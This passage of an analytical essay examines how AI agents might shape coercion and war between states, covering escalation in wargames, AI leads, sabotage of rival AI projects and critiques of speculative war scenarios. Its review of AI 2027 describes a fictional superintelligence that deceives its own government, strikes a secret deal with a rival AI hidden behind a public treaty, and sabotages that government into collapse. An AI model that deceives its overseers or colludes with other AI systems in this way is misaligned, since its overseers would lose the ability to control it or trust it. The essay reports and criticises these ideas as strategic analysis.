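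Fear may matter more over months than in a crisis lasting hours. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong. A government that expects to become helpless next year might attack this year. Schneider's finding concerns pre-emption, striking because an attack seems imminent, so it doesn't show how leaders would respond to a slow shift in power.

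Models may also be worse than people at calming a crisis. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Schneider, who has tested AI in wargames, told reporters, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (Futurism). She was describing earlier models, but no model made concessions in Payne's games, which suggests the problem persisted in early 2026.

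A model can affect whether a war starts without having authority over nuclear weapons. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. An automated defence could answer a cyberattack with an action that amounts to starting a war, or leaders could defer too readily to a system that advises them. The first becomes more dangerous when both sides automate. If each side's agents respond to the other's within a minute, they can exchange 60 moves during an hour-long meeting of ministers.

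Governments have taken a few steps to limit this danger. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would give states a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. A state whose agent had attacked the wrong target could use the forum to say so, although its rival might not believe it.

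### How long a lead lasts

Two states might avoid an escalating contest if one were so far ahead that the other did not try to compete. Brands holds that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", according to Alnajar's review. In the same book, Mark Leonard predicts that AI will become a commodity, which would erase any first-mover advantage. Alnajar points out that Brands also expects others to overtake first movers eventually. If so, stability that depended on US advantage would end when the US lost its lead.

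Current estimates put that lead at months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. AISI found a similar gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks. *The Great AI Game*, a report from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), compares this pattern to a rubber band, because open models keep snapping back towards the frontier.

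These estimates rely largely on models that outsiders can test, so they could understate the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 while testing models they had not released. But a country's best models may never reach its armed forces, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows.

A seven-month lead leaves little time for a campaign of coercion. By December 2026, the United States had been fighting or pressing Iran for more than nine months without a settlement, even though Iran's AI was much weaker. A state with a seven-month lead over a stronger rival would have to win faster than that, and would have to spend part of its lead testing its new model. The rival could hold out with less capable agents, as long as they could repair its networks faster than the attacker could disrupt them.

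Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why being first might not bring dominance. If AI improves through many levels, a state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Rivals can also keep the gap small by stealing the leader's model or by training their own models on its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies' security is too weak to stop the most capable states from stealing models, and that this will probably not change soon.

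If advanced AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation of AI, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. Jensen and colleagues' claim that the West might never catch up depends on something like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the question as open, because further improvements may also become harder to find.

Even if both sides had equally good models, one could run many more agents. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, cites Stanford University figures that put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The American figure rose to about $286 billion in 2025. The comparison leaves out government spending, which is substantial in China, but the difference is still large. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) argues that AI abilities spread rapidly, while rivalry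 increasingly depends on chips, data centres and how well institutions use them.

Leonard is therefore probably right about models, and Brands has a better case if the American advantage means computing power. But computing power helps more with searching for software flaws than with planning a campaign, and it does little to make a promise of restraint believable.

### Weaker states and armed groups

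As models spread, governments and groups that could never build them can also get AI agents. oiip argues that countries other than the United States and China can get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without developing frontier models. CIGI points to Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K2.6, which users can adapt to local languages and run without a giant data centre.

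Weapons can spread quickly once they are cheap. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have since reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones in combat, although the attacks had increased well before then. Kempkey and colleagues stress that armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI. The cartels' use of drones is evidence that a group can adopt a useful technology quickly, but not that it could run a campaign with agents.

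A non-state group such as a cartel would probably use agents for small demands. If it wanted police to stay out of one port, it could threaten a few officers and customs officials rather than the national government. Its victims would lose less by complying than a country asked to give up territory, and the group has no ports for the government to close. But the group would struggle to promise restraint, because a faction could leave with a copy of the agents and continue the extortion.

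Smaller conflicts could also draw in the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues describe this risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often attempts to defuse the crisis fail. The last factor is easy to underestimate. For illustration, if diplomats now defuse 95 of every 100 such crises and agents made the crises confusing enough to reduce that to 90, the number they failed to defuse would double from five to ten. Kempkey and colleagues recognise that AI might also help diplomats manage crises.

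Confusion about who is responsible would be a likely cause of failure. If a militia's agents shut down an American port during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might blame Beijing, which might be what the militia wanted.

### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

A government that thinks a lead in AI could be decisive has a reason to stop its rival from getting one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do this by sabotage. Their paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

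The argument begins with a state that races to build superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, it endangers everyone, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have reason to disable the project. They could begin with spying, then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the model or its training data. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at the data centre itself.

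Protecting the project would be very difficult. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state that understands these difficulties will not attempt to dominate, because it expects its project to fail. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers.

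*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, will stay stable only if states maintain it. It recommends that they make clear which projects would provoke sabotage and how they might respond, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. It also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, since a project that nobody could sabotage would remove the deterrent.

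*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack it can hardly miss, whereas under MAIM a state would attack first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers might soon produce. If AI improves gradually, there may be no obvious point at which a normal project becomes a bid for dominance. A state could then start a needless war by sabotaging a rival too early, or wait until sabotage might no longer work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, although they think carefully designed deterrence might help avoid one.

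Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave few traces, because these cause less diplomatic damage. Training runs are unpredictable, so engineers may mistake sabotage for a bug. But a state that doesn't know its project was sabotaged won't learn to stop, and may start again. Mueller worries that governments may sabotage one another's projects too often, including projects that threaten nobody, because a victim that can't identify the saboteur can't easily punish it.

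*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. This conflicts directly with the idea of leaving data centres exposed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) likewise favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war.

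The disagreement is mainly about how decisive a lead would be. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else, its rivals would have to stop it before it finished, and resilient data centres would make them more desperate. If a lead lasts only months and brings limited advantages, resilience is safer, because both sides can absorb a setback without going to war. The evidence on current models favours resilience, but it is less informative about AI that can improve itself.

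Even a successful MAIM regime would not prevent coercion by agents. A state could acquire very good tools for breaking into ports and power grids without appearing to seek superintelligence.

### Retaliation by force

A state that is losing a contest between agents can turn to other weapons, much as Iran did when it closed the Strait of Hormuz. A target with missiles could bomb the data centres that run the attacker's agents, and one with a navy could seize the attacker's ships.

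Retaliation limits what an attacker can demand. In the earlier example, the rival expected to lose 60 if it stayed on the island and 50 if it left: 30 for the island, 10 for the further demands that might follow, and 10 for the chance that its ports would fail anyway. Suppose the rival can bomb the attacker's data centres. If it did, it would lose 25 in the fighting, but the expected harm to its ports would fall from 60 to 20. Its total expected loss would be 45, less than the 50 from leaving. To get a concession, the attacker would have to demand something worth less than 25, because conceding would still carry the other 20 in expected losses.

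An attacker that hides its agents can avoid retaliation for a blackout, but once it demands something, such as an island, the target knows who is responsible. The attacker could try to avoid provoking a military response by launching many small attacks instead of one large one. NATO members anticipated this in 2021, when they declared that a series of significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack.

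Nuclear weapons protect a state mainly against the most serious demands. Few people would believe a threat to use them over a delayed shipment, since carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation. The threat would be more believable if a demand endangered the country's independence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion over its vital interests even without advanced AI. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and thousands fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, yet the United States has not forced it to give up its nuclear programme.

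Fearon thinks an attacker is very unlikely to succeed in using its agents to disarm the target first. A government can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks. If a rival built a perfect missile defence, the government could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory. The attacker would also have to get countless details right at the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse. Fearon admits to having no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort leaders or the people in the chain of command, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

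An attack with agents that is meant to stay below the nuclear threshold could still cross it by accident. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that a state attacking a rival's algorithms must take care not to blind the rival, because this could trigger a "dead hand" system like the one the Soviet Union built to launch its missiles. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical government or military sites if the attacks would disrupt its nuclear forces. An agent that copies itself from one military computer to another, as the US Army wants its agents to do, might enter a warning network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The officers who found it there might have only minutes to decide whether it was meant to delay a convoy or to prepare for a first strike.

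## Criticism of utopian and dystopian military futures

In two detailed stories about AI and war, almost nobody knows that anything is wrong until the conflict is over, unlike officers who find a rival's agent in a warning network. One story ends with civilisation in ruins and the other with a peaceful revolution, both in about 2030. Such stories reach people in power, and Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read the second. They cannot prove that wars like these are possible, but examining them step by step shows which steps are supported by arguments and which are only asserted.

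### A war that nobody sees

*War Becoming Phantasmal* (Zweibelson, 2024) begins with the question of who controls war. Premodern societies believed gods decided battles, and modern armies put human commanders in charge. Zweibelson expects future weapons to set their own goals. People would then be caught up in wars they neither control nor understand, and might be unable to tell whether a machine was protecting or imprisoning them.

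He turned this into fiction in his 2026 essay. The collapse to seventeenth-century technology begins when an American AGI persuades Washington to let it run all national defence. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI concludes that it is almost certainly under threat and attacks. A second story in the essay is closer to coercion. Chinese warships launch drones near Taiwan, the island's infrastructure starts to fail, and almost overnight 80% of Taiwanese no longer want to resist unification. Outsiders can see only that the other 20% seem to be people who rarely use computers or certain social media devices.

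| What must be true | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI by about 2030 | Test scores, recent progress and forecasts by AI researchers and executives |
| A government lets it run national defence | An argument that governments will fear falling behind rivals that do so |
| Each AGI tries to destroy the other | The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence would not want competition |
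| They can wreck nearly all advanced technology within hours | None |
| Nobody can repair or rebuild it | None |
| An AI can reverse a population's will almost overnight | No mechanism, only examples of present-day deception such as a voice-cloning scam |

Zweibelson acknowledges that today's AI cannot produce such a war and that his dates could be wrong by a decade or two. The weakest steps in his scenario are the destruction and the failure to rebuild. Malicious code can ruin many computers, but it cannot damage hand pumps, printed textbooks or engineers' knowledge. After a cyberattack in 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within about six hours. A worldwide failure would be far worse and might last for years, but Zweibelson does not explain why surviving engineers could not recover even the technology of 1900.

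The Taiwan story fits badly with the evidence on persuasion. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on an economic policy by about 1 percentage point. Suppose 20% of Taiwanese were already willing to give in. The AGI would have to win over another 60%, which would take about nine years at that rate, even if nobody changed their mind back. An AGI might persuade far better than a present-day chatbot, but it would also be trying to change minds about something people care about much more than an economic policy.

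### A bloodless coup

The second story comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario based on trends in computing, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The coup occurs in the more hopeful of its two endings, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best AI is deceiving it and slows down to build a safer one.

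By mid-2028 both countries have superintelligence. The American AI is loyal to its owners, but China's secretly is not. The Chinese AI offers the American one a deal to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs design a public peace treaty to hide their real bargain. In 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, the Chinese AI sabotages the government's attempts to suppress them, and a "magnificently orchestrated, bloodless, and drone-assisted coup" leads to elections.

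| What must be true | Support in the scenario |
|---|---|
| An American company builds superintelligence by 2028 | Detailed forecasts of computing power and research speed |
| It stays loyal to its owners | A sketch of a training method, with an admission that the technical assumptions are optimistic |
| China relies on a disloyal AI despite American warnings | An argument that China is behind and cannot afford to slow down |
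| The two AIs can enforce a secret deal | A mechanism, in which both countries install chips that run only an AI built to enforce it |
| Chinese officials never discover the real terms | None beyond the AIs' superior intelligence |
| Protests spread and the state cannot suppress them | A reason for the sabotage, since the AI already works inside the military, but none for the protests |
| Nobody dies, and elections follow | None |

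The scenario has less support as it moves from technology to politics, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. They compare guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The comparison is partly fair, because one can expect a grandmaster to win without knowing how. But a chess player controls their own pieces, while a coup depends on what thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials decide to do.

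In *AI 2027*, sabotage by the AI brings down China's government without bloodshed. Czechoslovakia's Communist leaders did give up power peacefully in 1989, after weeks of mass protest, and the army stayed out of it. But earlier that year, China's leaders had sent troops against protesters in Beijing, and the troops killed hundreds of people or more. Sabotage could prevent a similar crackdown if the government relied on drones and computer networks. It would work less well if a general went to the barracks and gave the order in person.

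The coup is not coercion, since nobody makes a demand of the Chinese government. The government loses because the system it relies on deceives it and then takes away its means of resisting.

The two stories also contradict each other. Zweibelson's AIs destroy one another because neither can tolerate a rival, whereas the AIs in the other story strike a bargain within weeks. Nobody has observed a pair of superintelligences, so both authors had to choose how theirs would behave, and the rest of each story depends on that choice.

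### Earlier promises of quick victory

Some critics of utopian and dystopian military forecasts give reasons to think the forecasts are wrong. Others explain why people want to believe them, but people could want to believe a correct forecast for the same reasons.

One criticism draws on history. Strategists have often promised that a new technology would make wars short. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombers would devastate cities so quickly that civilians would force their governments to make peace. He thought such wars might be more humane because they would end sooner. British planners also believed that bombers would quickly devastate cities, and in 1937 they expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in 60 days.

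German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War. Germany endured much heavier bombing, yet its arms production peaked in 1944. Both the hopeful and the fearful forecasts had overestimated the damage and how quickly people would give in. Japan fits the forecasts better, since it surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion, but its defeat was neither quick nor bloodless. By then, American bombers had burned most of its large cities and dropped two atomic bombs, most of its merchant fleet had been sunk, and the Soviet Union had just attacked.

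Agentic warfare is closely related to two ideas promoted in the 1990s. In 1996, Harlan Ullman and James Wade proposed "shock and awe", which was meant to affect an opponent's will, perception and understanding. In 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued for network-centric warfare, in which a force with well-connected sensors, commanders and weapons could act so fast that its enemy would run out of options.

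An American exercise gave an early warning in 2002, when Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise. The following spring, American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, much as supporters of the theory had predicted. The war continued until the end of 2011 and killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

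In both cases the technology did roughly what its advocates expected. Bombers reached their targets, and the networked army won its battles. But the forecasts were wrong that destruction or speed would make people stop resisting, which is also the least supported claim in the two AI stories.

Critics of a forecast can also be wrong. Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He calculated what modern rifles and artillery would do to advancing infantry and concluded that soldiers would have to dig in, neither side could win quickly, and the war would become a contest of economies that ended in hunger and revolution. Many officers dismissed him as a civilian who did not understand fighting spirit. The First World War killed around nine million soldiers, many of them in front of trenches like the ones he had described, and brought down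 the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies.

Bloch thought that a great war had become suicidal and mistakenly hoped governments would therefore give it up. He also underestimated how long states could keep fighting. But he gave reasons that others could check, such as the range of a rifle and the amount of grain a country imported, while his critics answered mostly with confidence in their troops.

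Three cases can't establish how often forecasts of a new kind of war fail, and people may remember the failures best. Germany did defeat France in six weeks in 1940. A defender of the AI stories could add that a bomber cannot study the people beneath it and change its approach, whereas a superintelligence could work directly on the political step that attackers with earlier weapons left to chance. This difference is real, so history cannot settle the matter, but the defender still has to explain how the AI would influence that step.

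### War as a technical problem

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that AI could never command well. The argument depends on a distinction between induction, which generalises from many past cases, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a puzzling fact. For example, an enemy brigade that stops using its radios may have broken equipment, may have withdrawn, or may be about to attack. Records of past wars can show which explanation has been most common, but an enemy who knows those records can make the rarest one true.

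Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn one into the other. They also point to undecidability, the mathematical finding that for some problems no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Even the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to contain such problems. They use the phrase "kitsch visions of war" to describe a flattering picture of war as a game of clever moves, with little confusion, politics or fear.

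The argument from undecidability proves too little. People play Magic: The Gathering well without a procedure that covers every possible game, and a commander only needs to do better than the enemy.

The claim about abduction has fared badly as a prediction. Breaking into an unfamiliar network involves a good deal of abduction. For example, when a server returns an odd error, the intruder has to guess what kind of software would produce it and then test the guess. OpenAI's models did this sort of work when they used previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, although anyone who accepted the argument in 2023 would have expected them to fail.

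In *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a more careful version of this argument. They argue that language models generate text from learned associations, and that the output only looks like abduction (inference to the best explanation), partly because of how companies design the interface. Even if this is true, an AI agent built on such a model could still shut down a port's systems. A claim about how a model arrives at an answer implies a limit on what the model can do only if it predicts particular failures, such as worse performance in situations unlike anything in the training data.

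A better reason to doubt AI generals may be that coercing a government doesn't give the quick feedback that breaking into a computer network does. A commander who guesses wrong about whether a government will concede may find out months later, after the only chance has gone. The enemy is also looking for the machine's blind spots. In 2023 a strong amateur repeatedly beat one of the best Go programs with an odd tactic that human players would have noticed. Another computer program had found the tactic for him, so his wins show that opponents can exploit a program's weaknesses more than they show that human reasoning is superior.

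An article in Military Strategy Magazine (2023) responds to another scholar's argument that AI will leave the nature of war unchanged. The scholar argues that AI compresses time but cannot make complex decisions, that it has human biases and solves human problems, and that war remains a human activity whose course people can choose. The claim about complex decisions has held up least well. The claim about human choice could still hold even if AI planned every operation, because governments would still decide what to fight for and when to stop.

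An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape decisions at the highest levels of command, and describes generals carrying out strategies that are "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible". Commanders might then keep the power to reject a plan but have little basis for using it, because they could not follow the reasoning behind the plan.

Zweibelson would probably agree with much of what Hunter and Bowen say about tidy accounts of war, since in his 2024 essay he accuses Western armies of treating war like Newtonian physics. But the same fault is central to his own story, in which the Chinese AGI calculates a threat and launches a response, and the war runs to its end without any political decision by China's leaders.

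### Who gains from the stories

In the short-essay collection *Myth, Power, and Agency*, Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) ask who benefits from these visions. They draw on the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the future that joins a technology to beliefs about how society should work. When enough officials and investors hold the same picture, it directs money and attention. A "myth" in this sense is a story, true or false, that makes one course of events seem natural and others hard to imagine.

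In one of the essays, Elke Schwarz examines how technology executives talk about apocalypse and salvation. She argues that claiming to know how the world might end gives a person authority over what everyone else should do about it, and that the sense of emergency shuts down debate. She calls this way of thinking "techno-eschatology", after eschatology, the branch of theology concerned with last things. Six months later, Zweibelson used the same word for the philosophy of war he wants Western governments to adopt.

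Marijn Hoijtink's essay examines the description of Ukraine as a laboratory for military AI. When a weapon fails in an experiment, its supporters can say they have learned something and should try again. Hoijtink concludes that this protects the enterprise from criticism, because success and failure both become reasons to continue. In a related argument, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had argued in 2022 that the Pentagon's plans to connect its sensors and weapons rested on a fantasy of seeing everything and hid earlier human judgements about whom to treat as a threat.

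These arguments mostly concern why people hold their views. Scale AI sells agents, but it can still be right about them. Scepticism can be self-interested too, since tank makers gain if armies doubt AI, and scholars build careers on criticism as well as on prediction. Kokotajlo's scenario, whatever its faults, is hard to explain as a sales pitch, because he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth.

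A source's stake in a claim matters most when nobody else can check it. Readers can redo a calculation about computing power no matter who published it, but they can't check a firm's account of a secret exercise, so the account deserves less trust if the firm sells the product that won. Hoijtink's point goes further than the others because it concerns whether claims about a weapon are true, as well as why people make them. If no result could ever count against a weapon, outsiders can't judge whether it works from its supporters' confidence.

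### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race between the United States and China for decisive AI superiority could create the race it describes. American executives and officials claimed that China was racing to build superintelligence first, but he found little evidence that this was China's aim at the time. Even so, a government that believes it is in such a race has reasons to cut back on safety and avoid cooperation, and a rival that sees this has reasons to join the race.

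The "missile gap" is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire, but many American politicians and analysts feared it was far ahead. The United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union, now behind, built until it had more long-range missiles than the United States. Both countries would probably have built some missiles anyway, but the false belief in a gap helped determine how many they built.

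Winner-takes-all stories create a particularly strong incentive to act first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, argues that if the first country to get superintelligence could use it for bloodless regime change, it would want to do so at once. A country about to come second would therefore want to disrupt the race before losing it, perhaps by bombing data centres. Alexander presents this as a danger that might also encourage a deal. Zweibelson recognises that fear of losing could make democracies reckless, but still urges them to win and to hold China back with sanctions and export controls. He also suggests that some governments might see a rival getting close to AGI as grounds for a nuclear first strike.

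People who publish such warnings can answer that silence would not stop the competition, which also has commercial causes, and that a frightening forecast sometimes helps people avoid what it describes. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that their scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation. Bloch also hoped that his forecast would help prevent the war it described. His work helped inspire the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where governments agreed on rules of war and a court of arbitration, but they still went to war fifteen years later.

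Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism gives officials a reason to be careful in how they use these stories, but it cannot show that the stories are false, since self-fulfilling prophecies come true. Two governments convinced that AI will be decisive can certainly produce an arms race, larger budgets and perhaps a war, but their conviction cannot make a coup bloodless or change a population's mind overnight.

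### The people in the war

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence draws attention and regulation away from harm that is already happening, because the hypothetical threat is more dramatic. That harm includes automated weapons targeting people's neighbourhoods. This is a reasonable criticism of priorities, but it does not make the hypothetical threat any less likely. A government can also work on both problems, and research on keeping military AI from exceeding its orders would help people facing either one.

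A forecast that leaves people out can be wrong as well as callous. Zweibelson writes that the people in his story "cannot be directly harmed" as their technology disappears. In the seventeenth century, the world's farms supported perhaps 600 million people. More than eight billion are alive today, and they depend on artificial fertiliser, refrigerated transport and clean water from electric pumps. Without these, most would die within a year or two. The story describes what would be the deadliest event in human history as a loss of comfort and knowledge. It also leaves out what governments, armies and neighbours would do to prevent the collapse, which is the main reason to doubt that it would be so complete.

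The Chinese coup scenario has similar gaps. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, and many of them would lose their jobs, influence or freedom if it fell. The scenario does not cover what happens to them, and even a bloodless coup can lead to violence later if people like these resist. In 2003 the American authorities in Baghdad dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of men suddenly had no income, many of them had weapons, and some joined the insurgency.

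A short scenario cannot follow everyone, and *AI 2027* does better than most by including job losses, an election, an angry public and a government-paid basic income. A defender could reply that a superintelligent administration would look after former party officials too. But at one of its most dangerous moments, the scenario gives the Middle East, Africa and South America a single sentence, in which they watch uneasily as they become irrelevant. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to a far stronger opponent in 2026, so it seems unwise to assume that everyone outside the two leading powers will only watch.

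### Holding sceptics to the same standard

Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction". The label is accurate, but it does not refute the scenario's claims. Sceptics also use fiction, and one Military Strategy Magazine article that questions the military's enthusiasm for AI makes its case with an invented lieutenant colonel in a command post.

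A useful forecast specifies an observable event, a rough date, and how the event would come about. Some of the best-known sceptical claims about AI do none of these. In 2023 an essay from the Carnegie Endowment reported that many computer scientists thought reliable AI would need fundamental breakthroughs, which "may never bear fruit". No event could contradict a claim that something may never happen. A footnote in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* says, citing one former insider, that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. Csernatoni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that claims about the imminent arrival of AGI lacked robust scientific support, but did not indicate what such support would look like.

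Kokotajlo and colleagues have done better on technology. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo anticipated $100 million training runs and controls on chip exports. Their 2025 scenario put China's best models about six months behind America's in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months. They also predicted that the newest agents of late 2025 would be good at hacking, which the Chinese campaign using Anthropic's coding agent confirmed. They said 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. None of these predictions concerns coups or secret treaties, so their accuracy lends very little credibility to those steps in the scenario.

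Zweibelson was sometimes too cautious. In February 2026 he wrote that AI could not yet produce a doctoral dissertation able to compete with human ones. Later that year, OpenAI's agents obtained their result on the Navier–Stokes equations. But his central idea is as hard to test as anything the sceptics have written, because if an AGI could defeat people without their noticing, they could not distinguish peace from a defeat that had already happened.

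Arithmetic supports sceptics' criticism of detailed stories. Even at 80% a step, the seven steps to the Chinese coup would all happen only about 21% of the time (0.8^7), and several of the steps look much less likely than 80%. One can accept nearly everything in the scenario about the speed of AI progress and still think this ending is very improbable.

The same arithmetic also weakens the claim that no state will ever win this way. Suppose there were ten independent routes to a nearly bloodless victory, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Finding a flaw in one story rules out only one route, so a sceptic would need an argument that applies to all of them. One such argument, suggested by the history of bombing and of Iraq, is that people under attack give in less readily than planners expect. But the attackers in those wars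 had no AI that could learn from each refusal.
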